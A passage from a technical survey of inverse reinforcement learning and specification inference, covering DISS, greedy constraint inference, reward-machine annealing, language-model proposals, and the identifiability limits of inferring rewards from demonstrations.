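Building the diagram can also take longer than using it. If the diagrams for two tasks have n and m nodes, the diagram for satisfying both can have up to n × m. In the experiment, this limit is 2.9 million for "avoid lava" and "recharge". The combined diagram has only 523 nodes, but such a small result is not guaranteed in general. A finished diagram immediately shows whether any sequence meets the task, because an impossible task has a diagram with a single "no" leaf. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is NP-complete in general, so no known method can build every diagram quickly, even for tasks with short formulas.

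The diagram compresses the memory that a candidate task already implies, but it doesn't infer what the demonstrator was keeping track of. Other researchers infer this with *reward machines*, small automata that record the agent's progress and use it to determine rewards. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, add history to the demonstrations and search for the reward machine with the highest posterior probability. Their method compared favourably with one that learns only yes-or-no rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, work out which trajectories are sufficient to learn a reward machine when the observer sees no rewards and has no labels for important events. Their method can also query extensions of particular trajectories, which reduces the data it needs.

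### Six demonstrations and eight tasks

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's test with eight candidate tasks used an 8×8 gridworld in which the agent slips one tile to the left with probability 1/32. The true task was the drying task with a limit of ten steps. They did not label the six demonstrations as successes or failures. Five succeeded, and in the sixth the agent ran out of time to dry off.

The candidates were the true task, its parts and the trivial task. The log-likelihoods are relative to the trivial task, which is equivalent to random behaviour. The counts in the second column follow from the description of the failed demonstration.

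| Task | Demonstrations that meet it | Nodes | Build time | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0.5 s | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 6 of 6 | 1,797 | 1.5 s | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 of 6 | 1,628 | 1.2 s | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 6 of 6 | 850 | 1.6 s | −10 |
| Recharge, avoid lava | 5 of 6 | 523 | 1.9 s | 4 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 6 of 6 | 1,913 | 1.5 s | −2 |
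| Recharge, don't recharge while wet | 5 of 6 | 1,842 | 2.0 s | 15 |
| All three (the true task) | 5 of 6 | 577 | 1.6 s | 27 |

The second-ranked task, which omits the lava rule, has a log-likelihood 12 lower than the true task's, so the demonstrations are e¹², or about 160,000, times as probable under the true task. A prior that halves a task's probability for every bit of description would rank the task without the lava rule first only if that rule took more than 17 bits to describe.

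Each diagram except the trivial one took between one and two seconds to build. The diagram for the true task has about a third as many nodes as the one for "avoid lava" alone, so a narrower task doesn't necessarily require a larger diagram.

### Why a task can score worse than random behaviour

Three tasks score below zero, which means that random behaviour explains the demonstrations better. These are the only nontrivial tasks that all six demonstrations meet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia say only that the likelihoods match expectations qualitatively, so the following explanation is an inference from their table.

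If every demonstration meets a task, the target satisfaction rate is 100%. In a random environment, an agent can approach this rate only by avoiding every avoidable risk, so the fitted λ becomes very high. Suppose that on the last step one of the four moves carries a 1/32 risk of slipping into lava and the other three are safe. The model gives the risky move a probability of 20% when λ = 10 but only 1.4% when λ = 100, compared with 25% under random behaviour. At λ = 100, eight such moves would lower the log-likelihood relative to random behaviour by about 23, even if the agent never touched lava.

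The demonstrations probably included some risky moves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that slipping made every demonstration that stayed out of the water suboptimal, and that these paths look more attractive without the lava rule. An agent that wants to recharge within ten steps has a reason to take a short route past lava, but the same route looks reckless for an agent that only wants to avoid lava.

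The two-step example shows the effect in isolation when the only demonstration is the one where the agent waits, then goes and recharges. The target is 100%, above the 75% limit, so λ rises as far as the program allows. At λ = 100, the relative log-likelihood is −24, even though the demonstration succeeded.

These negative scores come from how the method chooses λ. At λ = 0, the model matches random behaviour and scores zero, so the λ that makes the demonstrations most probable can never score below zero. Matching the satisfaction rate gives that same λ in a deterministic world, but it may not in a random one because of the luck term discussed earlier. In the two-step example, the λ that makes the demonstrations most probable is about 0.8, which gives a score of 0.02.

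By the same reasoning, the failed demonstration may have helped the true task. It lowered the target from 100% to 83%, which allows a more moderate λ. With only the five successes, the true task would have had the same problem as "avoid lava".

The score for "Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet" doesn't fit this explanation neatly. It is −2, higher than the score of either part, although all six demonstrations meet the combination too. The paper doesn't report the fitted values of λ, so it is unclear whether they account for the difference.

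A simple way to avoid extreme values of λ is to assume a level of competence for the demonstrator. In their 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had only one or two demonstrations and fixed λ at 10. Choosing λ so that the satisfaction rate came as close as possible to 80% gave nearly identical results.

### Scoring is not searching

The eight tasks are all possible combinations of three hand-picked rules, and the true task is the combination of all three. The experiment therefore shows that the likelihood can distinguish the true task from incomplete versions of it. It doesn't test the true task against wrong rules, such as "always touch brown before yellow", or against versions with an extra rule.

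The method also had no way to choose which tasks to score. In their talk slides for the paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia list comparing likelihoods as part of the work and searching for likely specifications as future work. At 1.6 seconds per diagram, building one for each of the 930 candidates in the earlier experiment would take about 25 minutes, and the skipping rule that saved time there is not valid for the causal model.

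## How are unordered or infinite pools searched?

The lattice search needs a finite list of candidates and a graph of which tasks imply which. Someone who doesn't know what kind of rule to expect may want a much larger pool, such as every task that a *finite automaton* can check. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to a table as it reads the colours of a trajectory. It accepts the trajectory if it finishes in an accepting state. The drying task needs four states: dry, wet, recharged and failed.

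With four colours, there are about 4 million ways to fill in the table for three states, 69 billion for four states and 3 × 10¹⁵ for five, although many of these describe the same task. Nobody knows in advance how many states the true task needs. The search also has no gradient to follow, because changing one entry can produce a completely different task.

Ordering the automata by implication doesn't help either, because the pool always includes one that accepts only the recorded demonstrations, and the skipping rule would select it.

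### Description length plus surprise

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues designed Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) for pools like this. It gives each candidate task φ an *energy*:

$$U(\varphi)=\text{size}(\varphi)+\theta\,h(\varphi),\qquad h(\varphi)=-\sum_i\ln\Pr(\xi_i\mid\varphi).$$

The size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton. The *surprise* h is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the causal model, and θ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets its weight. The posterior probability of a task is proportional to e^{−U}, so the task with the lowest energy U is the MAP estimate. With θ = 1, an extra rule lowers the energy only if it reduces the surprise by more than the number of bits it adds.

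Most of the bits describe transitions between memory states. A colour that leaves the state unchanged adds no bits, so the prior favours automata in which few colours change the state.

This prior makes it possible to compare infinitely many candidates. Each additional bit of description divides the prior probability by e, and at most 2ᵇ descriptions have b bits, so the total prior probability is finite. Because the surprise is never negative, once the search has found a task with an energy of 50, no automaton with a description longer than 50 bits can have a lower energy. The remaining finite pool could still contain about 10¹⁵ descriptions.

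### Where the agent's choices look odd

The task itself has no gradient, but DISS gets one from the demonstrations. It merges them into a *prefix tree*, where they share a branch until they first differ. Any other trajectory follows the tree until it leaves at a point called its *pivot*.

DISS combines the values of all trajectories that leave at a given pivot into one number, the *pivot value*. If the agent acts at that point, this is the log-sum-exp over the moves that no demonstration made there. If the wind acts, it is the average over the outcomes that no demonstration contains. The pivot values determine every probability along the demonstrations. The surprise is therefore a smooth function of a small set of numbers, and its slope with respect to pivot value V_k is

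$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial V_k}=\sum_{(i,j)}n_{ij}\,\big(p_{ik}-p_{jk}\big).$$

The sum runs over the agent's recorded choices, each leading from a point i in the tree to a point j. Here n_ij is the number of demonstrations that contain the choice, and p_ik is the probability that the modelled agent, starting from i, leaves the tree at k.

Suppose the candidate task is "reach yellow, avoid red" and the demonstration has two choices. The agent tries to go left, which has a probability of 0.6 under the model. The wind pushes it into water, with probability 1/32. The agent then heads for a brown tile, which has a probability of 0.1 under the model.

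| Where other trajectories leave the demonstration | Gradient | Change that reduces the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a different first move | +0.40 | Make these trajectories less valuable |
| The wind doesn't blow | −0.39 | Make them more valuable |
| The agent doesn't head for brown | +0.89 | Make them less valuable |
| After the move towards brown | −0.90 | Make them more valuable |

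The 0.89 comes almost entirely from the second choice. The model gave the agent a 90% chance of leaving the tree there just before that choice, and zero just after. The earlier choice to go left subtracts 0.01. The negative gradient for the wind also makes intuitive sense, because going left is more reasonable if the agent expected something good to come of it.

A longer demonstration would spread the −0.90 over many later steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used the full demonstration with a horizon of 15 steps and found the largest gradient at the water tile, just before the detour across brown.

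### From a gradient to a new task

A search can't set pivot values directly, but it can change which trajectories count as successes. With the rationality coefficient fixed, removing a trajectory from the task lowers the value of its pivot, and adding one raises it. DISS therefore repeats these steps, starting with no labelled trajectories:

1. Find a small automaton that agrees with all the labels so far. A SAT solver lists the 20 smallest, and DISS picks one at random, favouring short descriptions.
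2. Compute the causal policy for this task, and from it the energy.
3. If the energy is lower than that of the current task, move to the new task. If it is higher, move with probability e^{−increase/T}, where T is a temperature that falls over time.
4. After a move, compute the gradients and choose a pivot, favouring those with large gradients. Use the policy to draw a trajectory that leaves the tree there.
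5. If the gradient is positive, draw a trajectory that the task accepts and label it a failure. If it is negative, draw one that the task rejects and label it a success. Return to step 1.

The third step is *simulated annealing*, which accepts some bad moves early on in order to escape local minima. In the experiments, T fell from about 100 to 1 over 100 rounds. An increase of 10 in the energy therefore had a 90% chance of acceptance at the start and almost none at the end. Every ten rounds, the search went back to the labels behind one of the best tasks so far. (Some signs in the printed pseudocode are reversed, so that it would favour the smallest gradients and return to the worst task, but the prose gives the right directions.)

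In the gridworld, suppose the search already has the rules about yellow and red, and the first automaton it tries is "reach yellow, avoid red". The gradient is largest at the water tile. From there, the policy goes directly to yellow, and DISS records the trajectory as "blue, yellow". DISS labels this trajectory a failure because the current task accepts it and the gradient is positive.

The next automaton has to reject "blue, yellow", which it could do simply by banning water altogether. But then the agent has already failed when it slips, and its detour is no more likely than any other series of moves. The gradient is now towards making later trajectories more valuable, which can lead DISS to label "blue, brown, yellow" a success. Unlike a ban on water, the drying rule fits both labels.

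*L\*LM*, which builds on DISS, prints a set of labels that shows how they accumulate. Two are successes, "yellow" and "blue, brown, yellow", and seven are failures, including "blue", "blue, brown" and "blue, yellow". (The drying tiles are green in that version.) The two successes and these three failures are enough to show that the agent must recharge and must dry off first.

### One or two demonstrations

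Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments in the gridworld. In the incremental experiment, DISS received the rules about yellow and red, along with one unfinished demonstration that stops after the detour across brown. In the monolithic experiment, it received two complete demonstrations and no rules, and the pool contained every automaton over the four colours. The demonstrations were not labelled as successful or unsuccessful.

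DISS was compared with two alternatives. Enumeration tries automata in order of size and may skip those that reject the demonstrations. The random-pivot version of DISS ignores the gradient's size when choosing a pivot but still uses its sign to decide which label to change.

DISS found tasks with lower energy in fewer rounds than either alternative. In the incremental experiment, it found a probable task in fewer than six rounds. In the monolithic experiment, its best energy dropped sharply at round 15, when it found the rule that touching lava makes success impossible. The best automaton in each experiment included the drying rule. Both automata differed from the true task mainly on sequences that are hard to tell apart in this grid.

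| Search | Incremental | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 353 s | 542 s |
| Random pivots | 464 s | 764 s |
| Enumeration | 820 s | 617 s |

DISS was 2.3 times as fast as enumeration in the incremental experiment but saved only 12% of the time in the monolithic one. Planning for each new automaton took most of the time in every search. DISS saves planning time because it often returns to automata for which it already has a policy, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prefer to count rounds. The random-pivot version shows that large gradients are useful, but no experiment tests how much their sign contributes.

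These results come from one small gridworld, and the researchers made the problem easier by hand. They removed plain tiles from the labelled trajectories and merged repeated colours, which favours automata that don't count. The random-pivot version needed these changes, so they weren't a special advantage for DISS, but they make a task such as "stay on a brown tile for three steps" impossible to express.

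DISS also has trouble with redundant moves. In the corner of a grid, trying to go left and trying to go down may both leave the agent where it is. Although both moves then have the same future, the gradient calculation counts one as the agent's choice and the other as an alternative it rejected. This can lead DISS to label a successful demonstration a failure. The proposed remedy is to treat moves as identical until some candidate task gives them different values.

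There is no proof that DISS finds the MAP estimate. The gradient treats pivot values as independent, but a new automaton usually changes many of them at once. When *L\*LM* repeated the experiment, DISS alone never found an automaton with energy as low as the true one's before it ran out of rounds. The true automaton was in the pool, so DISS had not found the MAP estimate in those runs.

### Adding one constraint at a time

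Other searches avoid this difficulty by assuming more about the objective. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward as known and look only for states, actions or features that the agent must avoid. In the deterministic maximum-entropy model, forbidding something removes trajectories from the partition function Z but leaves the weights of the demonstrations unchanged. The best constraint therefore removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

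Suppose that under the model, 60% of trajectories cross tile A and 5% cross tile B, but none of ten demonstrations crosses either. Forbidding A makes each demonstration 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as probable, and all ten together about 9,500 times as probable. Forbidding B makes all ten only 1.7 times as probable. One backward and one forward pass give these percentages for every possible constraint, so the search doesn't need a separate plan for each.

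If the search could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would forbid everything the demonstrator never did. Scobee and Sastry instead add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. Finding the best set of a given size is a *maximum coverage* problem, for which this greedy method has a known guarantee. After i steps, it has removed at least

$$1-\Big(\frac{i-1}{i}\Big)^i$$

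of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. That is 75% for two constraints and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%.

The guarantee on the probability removed is only a weak guarantee on the likelihood, which depends on the probability that remains. If the best three constraints remove 99% of the probability, each demonstration becomes 100 times as probable. A greedy search that removes 70% as much makes each demonstration only 3.3 times as probable. With ten demonstrations, the two likelihoods differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

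Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The search found the obstacle but also added three constraints that didn't exist. In a simulated grid, it missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the agent would rarely have made that move anyway.

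McPherson and colleagues use the causal model and still score every possible constraint in a single backward pass. They also allow constraints that tolerate some risk, such as "never choose a move with more than a 25% chance of entering this tile". The strictest such limit that the demonstrations never break always has the highest likelihood. They also cite the greedy guarantee, but its proof adds up the probabilities of separate trajectories, which matches the likelihood only in deterministic worlds.

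All of these methods assume that every demonstrator wants the same thing. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* drops this assumption. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups with different preferences while inferring constraints that all groups share. In a 6×6 grid, the method used 20 unlabelled trajectories from agents that preferred either grass or rocks. It found the forbidden water tiles but also marked as forbidden some harmless tiles that no agent had visited.

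### Sampling formulas and annealing machines

Constraints can't express the drying rule unless the state records whether the agent is wet. Shah searches for rules about order, and limits the pool with the same kind of template as *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*. The template's clauses specify what must always hold, what must happen, and in what order. The user supplies the list of possible conditions and sub-tasks. The search then draws 10,000 samples with a random walk like the one used for numerical rewards.

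The walk is fast because the likelihood can be computed without a planner. Each additional clause that a demonstration meets doubles the demonstration's likelihood relative to a formula without that clause. Shah also tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses, but the posterior then put more weight on simple formulas with little content.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) reports run times of about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. A competing method, which searches formulas in order of length, took 33 minutes with three clauses but hadn't finished after 24 hours with five.

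Another test of the method used 71 demonstrations of people setting a table with up to eight items. If the required orders can form any set of separate chains, the template allows about 200 million formulas, so 10,000 samples cover at most 0.005% of them. The true formula was still always among the five most probable. Under a different prior, which arranges the sub-tasks in trees, the MAP estimate from all 71 demonstrations contained an extra rule that the fork must come before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule, so the method treated a common habit as a requirement.

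Reward machines can express more than pass or fail. Shehab and colleagues note that most ways of learning them need labelled states or rewards, someone to answer queries, or interaction with the environment. Topper and colleagues use only demonstrations. They assume they know the number of memory states and the possible reward values, so they only have to infer a transition table and a reward table. They rejected the lattice search because comparing trillions of pairs of machines would have taken weeks or months.

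The method is simulated annealing without a gradient. Each proposal changes several random entries in the tables, because changing one at a time left the search stuck in local optima. The prior favours transitions that give no reward and leave the memory state unchanged, much like a prior on description length. To keep the likelihood from outweighing this prior, the method raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, even when choosing the final answer. In the recharging gridworld, T ended at 200, so the 1,000 demonstrations had only as much weight as five.

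| Test | Demonstrations | Proposals per run | Demonstrator's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 100 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak or strong coffee | 300 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can beat the demonstrator because the demonstrator makes random errors, while the learner fully optimises the inferred reward. But a high score on one map, like good imitation, is weak evidence that the inferred machine is correct. The tests also kept only the best of three runs. The search must compute a new plan for each proposal.

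### Candidates from language models

A language model can propose objectives without a template or a fixed number of states, and its training covers many tasks that people care about. The search then uses the demonstrations to score the model's proposals.

*L\*LM* makes the smallest change to DISS, adding labels from a language model to those from the gradient. The model receives a description of the task and answers questions such as whether "red, blue" would be a success. Allowing up to 32 questions per round led to automata with lower energy, and many runs recovered the exact task. Even when the description included every rule, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton.

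The model could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Without the "unsure" option, it sometimes invented rules that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported. When the researchers asked it to write a whole automaton, the result looked almost random. They used Mixtral 8x7B, which is much weaker than the models of 2026, so this may no longer be true. The method guarantees a valid automaton that agrees with all the labels, but the labels can be wrong.

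*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) prompts a vision-language model to write whole programs that describe the demonstrator's goals and constraints. A planner helps score how well each program explains the demonstrations. In the next round, the model revises the programs using these scores and details of which goals or constraints failed. This feedback plays a similar role to the gradient in DISS, but it is in words, and the revisions are not guaranteed to be improvements.

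*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) avoids planning by using candidate programs that predict the agent's next action directly. A language model proposes the programs, and Bayes' rule weights them. Each program's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the observed actions. The result is a model of behaviour rather than an objective. A program that predicts "turn left at the lava" may fit every demonstration without indicating where the agent would go if the lava moved.

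GRACE, Sapora and colleagues' system for evolving reward programs, scores each program by how well it separates the expert's states from those of a random agent. When the language model revises a program, it receives the states that the program scored badly. In BabyAI, a set of simple maze tasks, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for a perfect score on held-out data. The search took about 2,000 language model calls for each simulated robot task.

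In a new BabyAI task about opening matching doors, GRACE's inferred reward got a perfect score, but agents trained on it succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. GRACE's score is not the likelihood of the demonstrations under a planning agent, so its best program is not a MAP estimate. Its programs take only the current state as input, so they have the same problem with the drying rule as constraints do.

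*CORE* (2026) also produces executable rewards, for agents that operate computer interfaces. It turns each recorded action into a short description, identifies the key steps and writes functions that check for them. This works well if the steps are essential to the task, but the reward could also include steps that are only the expert's habits.

A language model's proposals act as an implicit prior. We can calculate how much evidence a complicated rule needs under a description-length prior, but a language model may never propose an unusual rule, and then no number of demonstrations can select it. Weighting the proposals by Bayes' rule therefore only compares the proposed candidates with one another.

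The searches differ in how much structure they need, how often they must plan, and what they can promise:

| Strategy | Structure it needs | Planner calls | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice search | A finite pool with a graph of implications | None | The MAP estimate, with a uniform prior and nearly deterministic dynamics |
| DISS, from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | A way to find small tasks that fit labelled examples | One per new candidate | None for the MAP estimate |
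| Greedy constraints, from Scobee and Sastry | A known reward and a list of simple constraints | One per added constraint | At least 63% of the probability that the best set removes, in deterministic worlds |
| Sampling formulas, from Shah and colleagues | A template with known conditions and sub-tasks | None | The posterior in the long run, under a simplified likelihood |
| Annealing reward machines, from Topper and colleagues | A known number of memory states and known reward values | One per proposal | The best-scoring machine in principle, if cooling is slow enough |
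| *L\*LM* | The same as DISS, plus a description in words | One per new candidate | A valid automaton that agrees with the labels |
| *Rational Inverse Reasoning* | A language model that proposes goals as programs | At least one per candidate | None beyond a ranking of the proposals |
| *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* | A language model that proposes behaviour as programs | None | Approximate posterior weights among the proposals |
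| GRACE, from Sapora and colleagues | A language model and examples of non-expert behaviour | None for scoring, but some tasks need repeated training | Readable code, but not the best reward |

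## How far can the selected objective be trusted?

Even a search that always found the MAP estimate could return the wrong objective. Another objective may explain the behaviour equally well, the model of the agent may be wrong, or the candidate pool may lack the true objective. A robot that acts only on the most probable candidate can also do harm, even if every probability is correct.

### Many rewards for one policy

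Suppose we know the demonstrator's policy exactly. With a discount factor γ, the soft Bellman equations are Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

Any function of the state can replace V in this formula, which then gives a new reward. The action values for that reward are ln π(a | s) + V(s), and their exponentials add up to e^{V(s)} because the probabilities add up to one. The chosen function therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equations for the new reward, and the policy is unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that each choice of V gives exactly one reward and that no reward outside this set explains the policy.

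For example, suppose an agent has two places to be, the floor and a charger. Wherever it is, it chooses the charger for its next step 90% of the time. With γ = 0.9 and V = 0 on the floor, three choices of V at the charger give these rewards:

| Choice | Probability | V = 0 | V = 10 | V = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor to charger | 90% | −0.1 | −9.1 | 8.9 |
| Stay on the floor | 10% | −2.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
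| Stay on the charger | 90% | −0.1 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Charger to floor | 10% | −2.3 | 7.7 | −12.3 |

With V = 10, the agent is penalized for getting onto the charger and does it for the sake of later rewards, whereas with V = −10 it is rewarded for getting on and heavily penalized for leaving. No number of demonstrations in this world can distinguish the three rewards, because they all produce the same behaviour.

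In the 8×8 gridworld, a reward for every tile and move has 256 numbers. The four move probabilities on each tile add up to one, so the policy fixes only 192 degrees of freedom and leaves 64 free, one for each tile. A smaller pool of candidates, such as rewards with one weight per colour, excludes nearly all the alternatives that produce the same policy. But choosing that pool means making an assumption about the agent that the demonstrations don't confirm.

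### What a second world adds

Changing the discount factor makes the three rewards for the charger produce different behavior. If the agent cared only about its next reward (γ = 0), it would go from the floor to the charger 90% of the time under the first reward, 0.1% of the time under the second and almost always under the third.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two agents have the same reward but sufficiently different discount factors or dynamics, at most one reward explains both policies, apart from a constant added to every reward. Adding such a constant doesn't change either agent's decisions.

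*Potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for any function Φ of the state, gives one way to express "differ enough". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that we cannot identify the reward if shaping it with one function in the first world and another in the second gives the same result. For instance, changing the wind on a single tile adds at most four constraints, one per move, so at least 60 of the 64 free numbers remain. When two worlds are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can also cause large errors in the reward.

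A deadline can replace a second environment as a way to identify the reward. The agent's choices on the last step depend only on the immediate reward and the final reward, while its choices on earlier steps also depend on what happens later. In a windless 8×8 grid, an agent that starts in a corner can stay put by walking into the wall, and it can reach every tile within 14 moves. A theorem of Cao and colleagues then implies that 15-step episodes determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same over time and we know both the final reward and the policy at each step.

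Restricting the reward to the current tile is not always enough to identify it. Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move to a square of the opposite color at every step, with γ = 0.9, and we add 9 to the reward of every black square and subtract 10 from that of every white one. An agent on a black square gains 9, then loses 10 on the next step, which is discounted to 9, so the changes cancel. If the agent can stay put on even one square, the changes no longer always cancel.

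### Learned in one world, used in another

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) also let the reward depend on where an action leads, as when a robot gets a penalty for landing in lava. They prove that the causal model determines such a reward up to potential shaping and any change that preserves its average over next states. Ramachandran and Amir's model has exactly the same ambiguity. Neither kind of change affects how policies rank in the original world, but both can affect it in a new one.

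Suppose an agent is indifferent to a move that slips with probability 1/32. Two rewards explain this equally well:

| Reward | No slip | Slip | Average at 1/32 | Average at 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes slipping | +1 | −31 | 0 | −1 |
| Likes slipping | −1 | +31 | 0 | +1 |

If the wind doubles, the two rewards lead to opposite choices. Multiplying all four payoffs by 100 makes the disagreement 100 times as large and still leaves the agent indifferent in the original wind. An arbitrarily small change in the wind can therefore cause a large error.

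Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference between two rewards with a distance that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are opposites. If the dynamics change at all, some rewards that perfectly explain a policy in the original environment are the maximum distance apart in the new one. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

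These are worst cases. Skalse and colleagues note that their result about dynamics relies on rewards that depend on the next state. A prior against very large rewards for slipping would limit how bad these cases can get, but the demonstrations alone would not.

### Tasks that coincide in the test world

Task specifications leave less freedom, because a trajectory is worth either λ or 0, but two tasks can still require the same behaviour. In a grid without water, the drying rule never applies, so every trajectory either meets both the plain task and the drying task or fails both. The two tasks therefore have equal likelihoods however many demonstrations we collect. A prior that favours shorter descriptions then selects the plain task, and a robot that follows it in a grid with water will recharge while wet.

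Randomness can also hide a difference between objectives. In the earlier example with a calm and a windy corridor, an agent that wants to finish on the left of the two windy tiles chooses the windy corridor as often as one that wants to finish on the right tile. Under the causal model, we therefore can't tell from their choices which tile they want.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help in either case. The observer has to find a world where the remaining candidates lead to different actions, such as one with water between the agent and the charger.

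### A wrong model of the agent

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows how the agent turns its objective into behaviour. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors in this assumption are harmless. They judge an error by whether the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies, and whether it still ranks every policy correctly.

| Assumed agent | Right optimal policies | Right ranking of all policies |
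|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the assumption is exactly true | Never, except in a trivial world |
| Ramachandran and Amir's | If the real agent takes the best actions most often and sometimes takes each of the others | If only the rationality coefficient is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the weight on entropy is wrong |

The second row is fairly reassuring. The best action in each state must also be the most common one, but people's errors need not otherwise follow the assumed formula. This condition usually holds when errors are random slips of attention, but it fails when a driver habitually takes the wrong exit.

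None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a charger two steps away and a better one twelve steps away. The farther charger is then worth 2.9 times as much to it as the nearer one. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that the farther charger is worth only 11% more.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong by their measure. Potential shaping with Φ = 1,000 on one tile shows why. The added rewards cancel exactly at a discount factor of 0.90, but at 0.91 each visit to the tile changes the total by 10. Again, the error is large only because the pool contains very large rewards.

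Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, a very small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. This is less worrying than it first appears because the proof uses rewards close to zero. If two actions differ in value by 0.02, the agent picks the better one 50.5% of the time, and it takes about 40,000 recorded choices to put the estimate two standard errors from an even split. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such weak preferences from the pool.

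The learner can also be wrong about the options the agent had. If a person walks around a room because the door is locked, a learner that believes the door is unlocked may infer that the person dislikes the room. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such mistakes, which can be catastrophic according to Skalse and Abate. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced these errors.

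### Values or irrationality?

If we don't know how rational the agent is, we could try to infer its planner along with its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails even with perfect knowledge of the policy. Here are five explanations of an agent that always heads for yellow and avoids lava:

| Planner | Reward |
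|---|---|
| Plans competently | Yellow is good and lava is bad |
| Follows a fixed script whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Plans competently to get as little reward as possible | Yellow is bad and lava is good |

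All five explanations fit the behaviour perfectly. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward function it is given. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation extends to the new behaviour. If a robot tries to serve the agent's interests on this evidence, then whatever it does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

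Preferring simple explanations does little to separate the script, the highest-reward rule and the lowest-reward rule. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Running any compatible planner on its reward outputs the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three needs only a few instructions beyond those that produce the policy, so all are close to this minimum.

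A realistic account of a person probably needs many more bits. It has to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what the person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the script takes 1,020 bits and the realistic account takes 1,200, a prior that halves the probability for each additional bit makes the script 2¹⁸⁰ times as probable as the realistic account.

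The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The last row of the table doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the description, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

The closed-form score for task specifications is likewise symmetric between a task and its negation, and only the assumption that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance distinguishes them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions* because they cannot be derived from observation alone. Maximum-entropy methods also make a normative assumption when they fix the planner and infer only the reward.

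### Better assumptions and other evidence

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share normative assumptions, and hope that a few of these would be enough to infer the rest from data. Researchers have already modeled some specific departures from rationality, including discounting the near future too steeply and risk aversion.

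Another approach estimates the agent's beliefs along with its reward. The earlier agent, for example, can avoid four steps beside lava by taking a detour with a penalty of 5. If it skips the detour and knows that the chance of slipping is 1/32 per step, its lava penalty is probably below 40. If it thinks slips are ten times rarer, the penalty could be as high as 400.

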